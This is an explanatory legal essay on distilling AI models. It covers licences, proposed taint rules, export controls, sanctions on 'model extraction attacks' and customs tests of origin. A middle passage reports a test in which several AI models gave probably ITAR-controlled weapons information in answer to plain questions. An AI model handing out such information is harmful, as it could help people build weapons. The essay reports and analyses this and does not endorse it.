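| DeepSeek-R1, MIT licence (2025) | Allowed; DeepSeek's release notes mention distillation expressly | None |
| Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 licence (2026) | No restriction on using outputs | None |

Meta and Google have both loosened their terms, but the remaining conditions are easy to overlook. DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Llama 3.3, whose licence also requires the model's name to begin with "Llama", but called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

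The RAIL and Gemma definitions also depend on purpose. They probably cover Model S if B trains it to solve equations the way the teacher does, but probably not if B uses the teacher only to clean up scanned text, because then B isn't trying to make Model S perform like the teacher.

These terms can bind a chain of developers only if each one passes them on. Suppose A publishes its teacher under a RAIL licence and B trains Model S on the outputs. B must include the use restrictions in its contract with C, which then binds C. If B leaves them out, A can sue B but has no contract with C.

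Open-source software licences don't have this weakness to the same degree, because someone who copies protected code without following its licence infringes copyright even if they never signed anything. C's position is different because Model S contains none of A's weights and nobody is likely to own copyright in the answers. Without an underlying right, A can enforce its licence only as a contract, against people who agreed to it.

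### The proposal to presume a student tainted

A teacher may itself have been trained unlawfully, for example on pirated books. Copyright holders in those books would struggle to win a case against the student's developer, because the student's answers may not resemble any particular book. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes presuming that the student is tainted too. The idea comes from American criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search.

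Their rule would begin to apply only once a court had ruled that the teacher's training infringed copyright. The claimant would then have to show that the student was "principally derived" from the teacher. Copying the teacher's weights would meet this test, and so would distillation or training on a substantial amount of the teacher's output. After that, the student's developer would have to clear its model in one of two ways:

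- **Prove a clean lineage.** The developer produces auditable records of its datasets, licences and earlier versions of the model, showing an independent and lawful source.
- **Remove the taint.** The developer retrains on clean data or uses a technique that makes the model "unlearn" the teacher's influence, and independent audits confirm the result.

If the developer did neither, a court could choose remedies such as disabling the affected part of the model, ordering royalties, or barring the model's use for as long as lawful development would have taken. It would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases. Publishers including the New York Times have already asked courts to destroy OpenAI's models.

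The proposal would not help A against B, because breaching the teacher's terms of service doesn't trigger the presumption. But it could hurt B, even if B had paid for every answer. If a court found that A had trained the teacher on pirated books, the books' authors could invoke the presumption against Model S.

Model S would probably count as "principally derived", since Mukherjee and Chang include distillation in that term. They say that all the student's weights then inherit the taint, but this is too strong for Model S, because training on A's answers only adjusted weights that B had already trained. B could retrain the base on its own answers for about $0.5m in computing, and the control that scores 55 is already such a model. Removing the taint this way would lower the model's score by 15 points but would not require another $30m of pre-training, provided that the base was clean.

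No court has to adopt this rule, and copyright law has generally not worked this way. Mukherjee and Chang describe it as a rule of evidence that judges could create themselves. But they would let claimants sue over a model's commercial use without showing that its outputs resemble the original work, which nearly creates a new kind of liability. They would also put the full burden of proof on the developer, but their main example of such a shift is a patent statute that Congress passed.

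### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models because of where their training data came from. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-app company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete photos from deactivated accounts and the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built from improperly collected children's data.

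These orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data, a much broader test than "principally derived". A company could not keep a model by showing that the data had contributed little to it. But the orders bound only the companies that settled, so if the FTC ordered A to delete its teacher, B could keep Model S.

A 2023 settlement went further by requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images from its facial-recognition system and any algorithms they had developed from those images. The order still put the legal duty on Rite Aid, and it didn't address a model trained on another model's answers.

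### How far taint could spread

One objection to taint rules is that they have no clear limit on how far down a chain of models they apply. Developers train on public collections of DeepSeek R1's answers, then publish models whose answers are used to train others. If a court found R1's own training unlawful, a large part of the open-model community might have to defend its work. Small developers would find this hardest, because they keep fewer records and have less money for retraining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict taint rule in intellectual property could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe.

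Mukherjee and Chang answer that their rule would apply only after a court rules against the original teacher, would not cover trivial influence, and would let developers repair the affected part of a model. They expect certified clean datasets to lower the cost of compliance, and compare this with the growth of licensed music streaming after the courts shut down Napster's file-sharing service.

Requiring a court ruling limits when the presumption applies, but it could also make the rule less useful to authors. A wealthy developer can settle before a final judgment, as Anthropic did in the dispute over pirated books, and the presumption then never arises.

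The "principally derived" test is a weaker limit, because a claimant can apply it to each link in the chain separately. Suppose each model gets half of its ability from the one before. The fourth descendant then gets about 6% of its ability from the original teacher, but every link might still pass the test. Courts could prevent this by asking how much the latest model depends on the unlawful original, and not just on its immediate teacher. That would require measuring the dependence, and developers rarely train the control models needed to do so.

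## Export controls and sanctions on distilled models

No court has adopted the proposal to presume that a student model is tainted by its teacher, but American export law already lets officials control some foreign products because of the American technology used to make them. If country A is the United States, this kind of control could apply when firm B sends Model S to firm C, even though neither firm is American, but the current rules almost certainly don't require B to get an American licence. The US government has instead concentrated on firms that collect answers without permission, and so far it has mostly threatened them.

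### When American rules apply to a foreign product

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations to control exports of civilian technology with military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a classification number, which helps determine which destinations require a licence. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that an item of American origin is subject to the regulations even if it isn't on the list. For an unlisted item, the exporter usually needs a licence only for certain customers or uses, such as a company on the government's Entity List or a weapons programme.

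The regulations also apply to some items made abroad. They apply if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the item's value, known as the de minimis level. This is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea, but any amount of some especially sensitive content is enough. The regulations can also apply if the item is a "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning the "immediate product" of using it. Each direct-product rule also lists the products, destinations or customers it covers.

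Model S is not of American origin in any ordinary sense, since B trained all its weights outside the United States. The regulations contain no test for when training on an American model's answers makes a foreign model American. B would be in a weaker position if it had started from A's unpublished weights, because it would then be passing on a modified American item. The location of C's copy also matters, because the regulations cover everything located in the United States. An unpublished copy on a server in Virginia would be subject to them when C sent it abroad.

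The American content in Model S looks small:

$$\frac{\text{value of A's answers}}{\text{value of Model S}} = \frac{\$1.5\text{m}}{\$32.2\text{m}} \approx 4.7\%.$$

This is below both de minimis levels, and the true figure is probably zero. Only controlled content counts, meaning content that would itself need a licence for the destination, and ordinary answers about mathematics or programming would not need one. The content also has to be part of the product, and the answers arguably are not.

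If officials did count the answers, the result would depend on how they valued Model S. The regulations use market prices, not costs. The same $1.5m of answers would exceed the 25% level if Model S were worth less than $6m, and the 10% level if it were worth less than $15m. B could not lower the share by using false accounts to get the answers, because the answers would have the same market value.

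The direct-product rules fit distillation better, because they depend on how an item was made, not what it contains. A government lawyer could argue that Model S is a direct product of the teacher. B's lawyer would reply that the teacher directly produces only its answers, and that B's own software made Model S from them. The definition doesn't settle this. The government would still lose, because no current rule lists closed model weights as the American technology, or AI models as the foreign product. The rule on advanced computing, for example, covers chips, computers and the technology for making them.

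### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to add model weights to the control list. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, whatever the destination. Companies headquartered in the United States or in any of 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally use an exception. BIS would refuse everyone else a licence by default.

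The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than would be needed to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Distillation makes this exemption hard to apply. Suppose B published a student that performed like models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. If BIS counted the computing needed to reach that level without a teacher, closed models trained with less than 3 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt. If BIS counted the smaller amount needed with a teacher, the published student would not have changed the threshold.

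A new direct-product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad if they were above the threshold and came from a data centre with specified advanced chips that were subject to American regulations. A note included weights that someone had "further trained or modified", for example by fine-tuning them or storing them at lower precision. The provisions on foreign weights did not mention distillation or synthetic data.

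This control would not have applied to Model S, because training it took only about a tenth of the threshold. If B's pre-training had used 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, BIS would have controlled Model S because of the chips, even if B had never bought an answer from A. Control under the rule therefore depended on a model's base and hardware but not on its teacher.

BIS also did not restrict access through an API. Its conditions for approved overseas data centres allowed operators to sell a controlled model's answers, unless the government later restricted this in the United States too. Operators had to limit how fast information left any interface to the weights and protect some interfaces against "model extraction attacks". These requirements were meant to prevent copying of the weights, but limits on the volume of answers could also have slowed distillation.

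The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. No entry on the control list now covers the weights of general-purpose models as such. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the regulations, so a company may need a licence to send them to a listed firm or for a prohibited use. Published weights are generally not subject to the regulations.

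### Are the teacher's answers exports?

Some of the teacher's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law controls information based on its subject, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover information needed to design or produce a weapon, and BIS's regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use controlled civilian items.

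The Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons technology. In at least one category, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled under ITAR. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how useful the information is.

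The exporter would most likely be A, because it runs the teacher and decides who has access. Civil liability doesn't require fault, so A could still be liable for breaking export law if B used false accounts to obtain a controlled answer. A also could not easily rely on the exemption for published information, because an answer written for one customer is not available to the public.

A few controlled answers would hardly affect Model S's status under BIS's de minimis rule, because at the price B paid, 1,000 of them would be worth $1,500, or less than 0.01% of what Model S cost. ITAR has no de minimis level, so even one answer about a weapon could matter if Model S's weights still contained the information. A reasonable test would be whether Model S can reproduce that information, but neither BIS nor the State Department, which administers ITAR, had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs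 when Just Security published the article.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter directing it to deny all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. R Street, a think tank, says Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, because its sign-up process didn't record nationality and users can disguise their location. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

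Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the department had this power. Within the United States, the regulations restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who reads a model's answer never sees its weights, design or source code. According to the essay, the government's likely reply is that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay compares this to software sold in machine-readable form, from which engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code with a lot of work. The regulations don't treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

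The comparison favours Anthropic, although recent campaigns suggest that large-scale distillation is possible in practice. The government's position also conflicts with BIS's usual view, which, according to CNAS, is that selling a model's answers through an API does not supply a controlled item. Lawfare suggests a narrower theory, in which particular answers count as technology if they help someone develop or use controlled equipment, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to block the whole model.

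Lee, Ramsden and Loring (2026) report in *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* that the department lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. That did not settle whether access is an export. If it is, B could have received controlled technology whenever it queried the teacher, which would strengthen the direct-product argument against Model S. But a licence requirement for access would still fall on A. R Street also points out that the letter did not stop an American from querying the models and sending the answers abroad, where B could train on them just as well.

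### Measures aimed at the distilling firm

On April 23, 2026, the White House issued memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation by foreign companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the government to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

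A House committee had unanimously approved a more specific response the day before the memorandum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 8283, would penalise "model extraction attacks". In the version introduced on April 15, this means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The distiller must also have done at least one of three things:

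- got round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breached terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume of queries, coordination between accounts and a match with another model's development schedule. The definition excludes training that the owner has authorised. B would therefore fall outside it if B had paid A and kept to the agreement, but would be an attacker if it had used false accounts, even though the resulting weights could be identical.

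This definition sets no minimum scale and counts any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", even outside China and Russia. A Canadian hobbyist who trained a small model on a provider's answers in breach of its terms would technically qualify. The definition excludes American companies such as xAI. CNAS's narrower definition covers only extraction at scale for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

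H.R. 8283 would give the State Department 180 days to identify model extraction attackers and the firms that sell them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days of the law's enactment, a committee of agencies would also have to vote on whether to put certain firms on the Entity List. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for firms identified for attacks that occur after the initial assessment.

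The president could also block the property of any identified attacker, regardless of when the attack took place. Anyone who violated the block would face the ordinary penalties for breaking emergency sanctions. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1m and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

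FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that Chinese firms can get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that the bill would close this loophole. This overstates how far distillation can replace training. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo that also favours government action, notes that large-scale distillation requires a lot of computing too, so chip controls still limit it.

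The bill leaves blocking sanctions to the president's discretion. Just Security considers this an advantage, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if a firm stops distilling. That discretion also makes the threat easier to ignore, especially since Washington has often responded weakly to Chinese intellectual property theft. When the dispute over Kimi K3 broke out in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, Axios reports. As of October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

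H.R. 8283 was still a proposal in early December. In the spring, Just Security had suggested that legislators might attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering chip controls for the bill in December. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

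### What sanctions would mean for Model S and its users

If the government put B on the Entity List for taking A's answers through false accounts, suppliers would need a licence to send B anything subject to American export rules, such as advanced chips, and the government would normally refuse it. Customers could still buy Model S, because the list restricts only what others send to B. CNAS adds that the listing might not stop A from answering B's queries, because BIS doesn't treat those answers as controlled items. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology.

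Zhipu's record suggests that placement on the Entity List alone may not deter distillation. Just Security notes that BIS listed the Chinese developer in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic nevertheless accuses Zhipu, in its September report, of distilling Claude in 2026. Other Chinese firms have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A BIS rule automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but BIS suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

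Emergency sanctions are stronger. CNAS proposes an executive order that would first bar American cloud and AI providers from serving designated Chinese developers, and later block all dealings with those that continued. A full block would prevent Americans from paying B for Model S. Because these sanctions extend through ownership, the block would also cover any company at least half owned by B, but not an independent company that had built its own product on B's model.

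The position of Model S's existing users would be uncertain. If B had published the weights under a permissive licence, an American company might already be running its own copy without paying B. Just Security says blocking sanctions would raise "hard questions" for such companies. The companies might argue that published weights count as "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from such sanctions. C, which is independent of B, could keep its copy. But if C owed B a share of each sale, B might have an interest in that money, and American customers would have to be careful about paying C.

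A 2022 law on trade-secret theft could affect more companies. According to IAPS, it requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft that threatens American security or economic stability. C might count as having benefited if it knew how B had obtained the answers. The government would first have to show that the answers were trade secrets, which IAPS acknowledges would be a novel interpretation.

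| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Main target | Effect on Model S and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Rescinded | Exporters of large closed models | None, because Model S is below the threshold |
| Entity List | Available, but not used over distillation by October | B as a customer for American items | No direct restriction |
| H.R. 8283 | Proposed | B, sellers of false accounts and some affiliates | None from the public list; possible blocking sanctions |
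| Emergency blocking sanctions | Available to the president | B and companies it mostly owns | Americans could not pay B; existing copies are a harder case |
| Trade-secret sanctions | First used in February 2026 | Thieves and those who knowingly benefit | Possibly C, on a novel reading |

None of these measures would make Model S itself a controlled item because of its teacher.

### China's draft controls

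China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

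On this account, the controls would not normally cover a foreign model distilled from a Chinese one. An American company that trained on answers bought through a Chinese API would be using an exempt form of access, and one that trained on a published model's answers would be using public technology. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which was trained partly on Kimi K2.5's answers, seems to be the second case. The controls could apply if a Chinese company trained the distilled model in China and then deployed it abroad, but that model would then be an export in its own right.

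The American rules and the Chinese draft therefore have a similar gap, since neither controls a student model merely because of whose outputs it was trained on. But American officials want to keep Chinese developers away from closed American models, while China's draft leaves access to Chinese models open. That suits China, whose companies publish many of their best models. The House committee's November report calls this openness a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI.

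### Should export controls follow the student?

The best argument for controlling student models by lineage is that access controls come too late once someone has the original model's outputs. CNAS warns that after one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models. Just Security describes a similar process, in which a few laboratories publish models and methods that spread the gains to companies that never queried an American model. Sanctions on the original distiller would not affect those companies, but a lineage rule could.

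The exemption for published weights makes a lineage rule difficult to apply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published weights, so a rule that kept the exemption would miss many of the distilled models that worry US officials. Removing the exemption would restrict files that people around the world have already downloaded, and would also affect American companies. The House committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. Without the exemption, Inkling might also need a licence if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

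Officials would also need to set a minimum level of influence, or one stray answer could make a model subject to export controls. Suppose they applied the 25% de minimis level to ability instead of value. Compared with the control that B trained on its own answers, A's teacher contributed 15 of Model S's 70 points, or 21%, so Model S would not need a licence. Compared with the untrained base, the teacher contributed 30 points, or 43%, so it would. Exporters need to know whether they need a licence before they ship, and few have trained a control for comparison.

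Sokhansanj argues for policing access instead. Governments and developers would share information about false accounts and proxy networks, and prosecutors could charge people who evade a provider's attempts to block them. This avoids giving developers a new property right in their models' answers, which they could use to suppress legitimate competitors. Officials can also prove that an account was false more easily than they can prove that a teacher model influenced another model's finished weights, because the evidence is in the provider's logs.

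Policing access has weaknesses. Nobody can recall answers a provider has already given out, and a distiller may not need an account, since Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Still, policing access would cause fewer errors than restricting models by lineage, and it would put the burden on the firms that broke the rules. If officials fear that a particular student model could help someone build a weapon, they can test it for that ability. A restriction based on the result would also cover equally dangerous models that had no American teacher.

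## How customs law decides where a product was made

A government that wants to treat AI models differently depending on where they were made could borrow from customs law, because customs officials have long had to decide the origin of goods with parts from many countries. They normally choose a single country. In American law, it is usually the last country where the product underwent a substantial transformation, meaning it became a new article with a new name, character or use.

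### What depends on origin

A product's origin can change how much duty an importer pays. In *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Court of International Trade heard the case of a company that was moving production of backup power supplies from China to the Philippines. Since July 2018, an extra 25% tariff had applied to such devices of Chinese origin. On $1m of imports, a Philippine origin would save the company $250,000.

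American tariffs have changed a lot since then. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers (International Trade Insights, *Trade Newsletter February 2026*, 2026). In July, the government introduced new tariffs on 60 economies that it says do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour (International Trade Insights, *Trade Newsletter July 2026*, 2026).

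Importers also have to mark most foreign goods with their country of origin, so that buyers can take it into account. For many government purchases, American agencies can buy only products from the United States or from countries on an approved list.

Governments have never agreed on a common test for deciding a product's origin in ordinary trade. The customs lawyer Peterson, in *Substantial Transformation*, describes negotiations that began in 1995 and ended about eight years later without consensus even on basic principles. Some countries ask whether the product has become something new, as the United States usually does. Others look for a change in its tariff classification, measure how much of its value comes from each country, or specify a manufacturing step that confers origin.

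### Name, character or use

The American test goes back to *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908). The brewer had imported corks from Spain, paid duty on them and exported them in bottles of beer. By law, a company could recover 99% of the duty on imported materials if it used them to manufacture something in the United States and then exported the product. The brewer claimed $27,000, arguing that its treatment of the corks counted as manufacturing.

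Workers sorted and branded the corks, blew out dust and insects, washed and steamed them, and sealed their pores in a bath of glycerin and alcohol. The process took up to three days, and untreated corks would have spoiled the beer. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused the refund because "a cork put through the claimant's process is still a cork." It held that manufacturing had to produce a new and different article "having a distinctive name, character, or use."

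In *United States v. Gibson-Thomsen Co.* (1940), an appeals court applied the same idea to origin labels. *A Brief Overview of Several Decisions Discussing Substantial Transformation*, by the government lawyer Kenner, summarises the facts. A company imported wooden brush blocks and toothbrush handles from Japan, drilled holes in them, and inserted and trimmed the bristles. The imported handle made up 30% of a toothbrush's value, the bristles 40% and the labour 20%. The court held that the finished brushes were American, so they did not need a Japanese label.

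Drilling holes is no more sophisticated than the brewer's chemical bath, but it helped turn a block of wood into a hairbrush, while the bath only made a better cork. Later courts have had more trouble with products that were nearly finished when they crossed the border. The table gives some of the results Kenner and Peterson describe.

| Case | Starting article | Later work | New origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
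| *Uniroyal* (1982) | Shoes complete except for the outsole | Attaching the outsole | No |
| *Belcrest Linens* (1984) | Embroidered cloth with cutting lines marked on it | Cutting and sewing it into pillowcases | Yes |
| *Superior Wire* (1987) | Steel rod | Drawing it into wire | No |
| *National Hand Tool* (1992) | Forged tool parts | Heat treatment, plating and assembly | No |
| *M.B.I. Industries* (1992) | Binders and filler sheets | Combining them into photo albums | Yes |

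Judges usually give a change of name the least weight. They assess character by looking for changes in shape, material or physical properties, and use by asking whether the product now has a different use. Some also compare the work done in each country. In *Uniroyal*, attaching the sole took about an eighth of the time and cost of making the rest of the shoe.

### When a part already has its purpose

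In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled on the origin of a military flashlight. Energizer assembled it in Vermont from about fifty parts, nearly all of them Chinese. Assembling, testing and boxing each flashlight took just over seven minutes.

The court held that the flashlight was Chinese because its parts had not changed in name, character or use. It found that a switch lever was still called a switch lever in the finished product, and that the parts' character was the same because none had changed shape or material. Their use was also the same, because every part, including wires already cut to length, arrived with a "pre-determined end-use" in this particular flashlight.

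Energizer pointed out that American production accounted for 45% of the flashlight's $23.55 cost. The court gave this figure little weight and called the work simple assembly, noting that nineteen of the parts were screws, washers or nuts. It left open the possibility that more complex assembly could change a product's country of origin, but set no minimum assembly time or number of parts.

This reasoning is problematic because manufacturers order most parts for a particular purpose. In an earlier ruling in the Cyber Power case, in 2022, Judge Leo Gordon wrote that if a pre-determined use always ruled out a transformation, even the pillowcases in *Belcrest Linens* would have failed the test. Gordon also observed that a finished flashlight plainly has a different name, character and use from a pile of fifty parts.

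After a trial, Gordon rejected both a test that looks only at a product's most important component and one that requires a change in each component separately. Cyber Power still won on only one of its six models, for which it proved that a factory in the Philippines had made even the main circuit board, which contained 128 types of component. The boards in the other five came from China, and the company's mostly undated documents did not show what its Philippine workers had done to the particular devices in the shipment. Cyber Power lost on those five for lack of evidence, and the U.S. Court of International Trade did not decide whether final assembly alone would have been enough.

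American customs officials have continued to rely on pre-determined use. Trade Law Daily (2023) reports a later ruling on an actuator, a device that turns electrical power into movement, which a company assembled in Mexico around a Chinese motor. Customs ruled that the actuator was Chinese and said the Cyber Power judgment "did not overrule" earlier decisions. In Law360's *Top International Trade Rulings of 2023 So Far* (2023), the trade lawyer Joshua Morey calls the correct analysis "unsettled".

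Focusing on the most important component can also produce strange results. Peterson describes a printer that a company assembled in the United States in 40 minutes, using about 1,100 parts from four Asian countries. In 2018, customs ruled that the printer was a product of Japan, although it had never been assembled there, because its main circuit board and firmware (built-in software) were Japanese.

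Peterson represented Cyber Power and could be expected to criticize customs. But Kenner, who argued the Energizer case for the government, agrees that the line is hard to draw. Kenner also suggests that courts now demand more complex work than they did in 1940, and wonders whether the judges who decided *Gibson-Thomsen* would have called the flashlight American.

### Tariff shift

A tariff-shift rule is meant to avoid such arguments by relying on product classifications. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first two digits of a product's code give its chapter and the first four give its heading. If manufacturing in a country turns foreign inputs into a product with a sufficiently different classification, the product originates in that country.

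| Product | Chapter | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 1001 |
| Wheat flour | 11 | 1101 |
| Bread mix and dough | 19 | 1901 |
| Bread | 19 | 1905 |

Suppose a bakery in country B imports flour from country A and bakes it into bread. The rule for bread might require every foreign ingredient to come from a different tariff chapter than bread. Flour is in chapter 11 and bread is in chapter 19, so the bread originates in B. Officials do not have to decide whether bread has a different character from flour.

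If the bakery imports ready-made dough and only bakes it, the bread fails the same rule, because dough and bread are both in chapter 19. It would pass a rule that required only a change of heading. The rule's drafters therefore have to decide how large a change to require for each product.

Without exceptions to the rule, one small ingredient could disqualify a product. Suppose a $2.00 loaf is mostly imported flour but also contains 10 cents' worth of imported bread mix, which doesn't shift because it is already in chapter 19, bread's own chapter. Many trade agreements have a de minimis allowance for such inputs. If the allowance were 10% of the loaf's value, the bread mix, at 5%, would not disqualify the loaf. Export law uses the term "de minimis" for a different calculation.

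Tariff-shift rules are more predictable than substantial transformation, but they rely on a catalogue designed for charging duties, not for deciding origin. Peterson gives the example of silicones, where a single code covers thousands of products and the raw materials for making them. A factory could turn those materials into something entirely different without changing the code. Companies also have to classify every foreign input, including ones they will never ship across a border in that form.

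The United States uses tariff-shift rules to decide how importers must mark goods from Canada and Mexico. For goods from most other countries, it uses the substantial transformation test. The same manufacturing could therefore confer origin in Mexico but not in the Philippines.

### Value content

A value-content rule sets a minimum share of the product's value that must come from a particular country or group of countries. Under the free-trade agreement between the United States and Bahrain, for example, a product must be a new article and must also satisfy

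$$\frac{\text{qualifying materials} + \text{qualifying processing}}{\text{appraised value of the product}} \ge 35\%.$$

If a Bahraini bakery puts $0.24 of local ingredients and $0.50 of local processing into a loaf valued at $2.00, the local share is 37% and the loaf meets the threshold. If the bakery becomes popular and the loaf's value rises to $2.20, the share falls to 33.6% and the loaf fails, even though it is made the same way. Peterson makes this objection about goods that sell at a premium for their design or intellectual property. Thresholds also vary with the aims of each trade programme, and officials may need to inspect a manufacturer's accounts to check the figures.

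A product's origin can depend on which test is used, as Energizer's flashlight shows. It was Chinese under the substantial transformation test, but its American production costs came to about $10.60. If all of those costs had qualified, the flashlight would have met a 35% threshold at any value up to about $30.

Materials from a third country can sometimes count towards the threshold. In *JBF Bahrain W.L.L. v. United States* (2026), a case about plastic film made in Bahrain from such materials, the U.S. Court of International Trade held that their cost counts only if they undergo two substantial transformations, first into an intermediate product and then into the final one. If a Bahraini bakery imported flour and baked it, the flour would change only once, so its cost would not count. If the bakery imported wheat and milled it first, the cost of the wheat could count, provided that milling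 and baking each qualified as a substantial transformation.

JBF wanted the court to use a tariff-shift test instead. The two governments had agreed to that test in a side letter, and customs had put it in a regulation. But Congress had written substantial transformation into the law, so the court held the regulation invalid. It added that JBF had misread the regulation anyway, because the tariff shift also had to happen twice.

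The remaining approach is to name the manufacturing step that confers origin. This is easy to apply when everyone knows which step is important, but it can ignore most of a product's value. Peterson describes a $200 down comforter made from $5 of cloth. Under the American rules for textiles, the comforter comes from the country where a mill wove the cloth, even if workers in two other countries sewed and filled it.

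### Where software comes from

Programmers write source code, which people can read but a computer can't run directly. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, which the computer can run. When different teams write different parts of a program, developers combine and compile them in a step called the software build. U.S. Customs and Border Protection has repeatedly ruled that software originates in the country where this step takes place.

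An early example is its ruling for the software company AvePoint, *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013). AvePoint wanted to sell the US government a program called DocAve, which teams in the United States and China had developed together. The company estimated how the working hours were divided.

| Step | Hours in the US, as a share of the total | Hours in China, as a share of the total |
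|---|---|---|
| Research | 18% | 2% |
| Designing the interface | 10% | 0% |
| Specifications and architecture | 10% | 0% |
| Writing source code | 5% | 20% |
| Software build | 15% | 0% |
| Testing | 5% | 10% |
| Preparing for distribution | 5% | 0% |
| Total | 68% | 32% |

Chinese programmers spent four times as many hours as American ones writing the source code for DocAve, a software product. But the separate modules could not run until the American team had combined, corrected and compiled them. Customs ruled that this process had transformed the modules into a new article, and that DocAve was American. It also mentioned that 68% of the total work had taken place in the United States.

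To support this, customs cited *Data General v. United States* (1982), where a court held that programming a blank memory chip transformed it. Before programming, the chip could not store or retrieve anything, and programming physically changed it by opening or closing tiny fuses. The court also stressed the time and expertise engineers needed to design the fuse pattern. A software build changes no hardware, so customs was extending the precedent.

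In later rulings, customs relied less on where the rest of the work was done. In 2016, it decided that four programs with source code from Malaysia were last transformed in the United States, where the developer compiled them and put them on discs. It reached a similar result in 2019 for software partly written in Canada.

In May 2025, customs ruled on identity-management software from Unifyia (*U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979*, 2025). Engineers in the United States designed the software, and a team in India wrote 80% of its source code. The American team then debugged the code and started an automated process that compiled it. Customs placed the last substantial transformation in the United States, reasoning that a set of instructions had become a working program.

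Customs went further that August in another ruling for AvePoint, published as *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025). The product, which moves a customer's files into Microsoft's systems, had the same division of hours as DocAve. This time, customs ruled that the build alone was "sufficient to create a new article", without relying on the 68% American share.

This rule is easy to apply, but it can place a program's origin outside the country where most of the work was done. Suppose programmers in India spend 10,000 hours writing a program, and a server in Virginia compiles it in ten minutes. Under Customs' reasoning, the last transformation would occur in the United States. If the company moved the server to India, the same program would be Indian. The American teams at AvePoint and Unifyia did much more than compile, so those rulings didn't involve such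 an extreme case, though the Malaysian ruling comes close.

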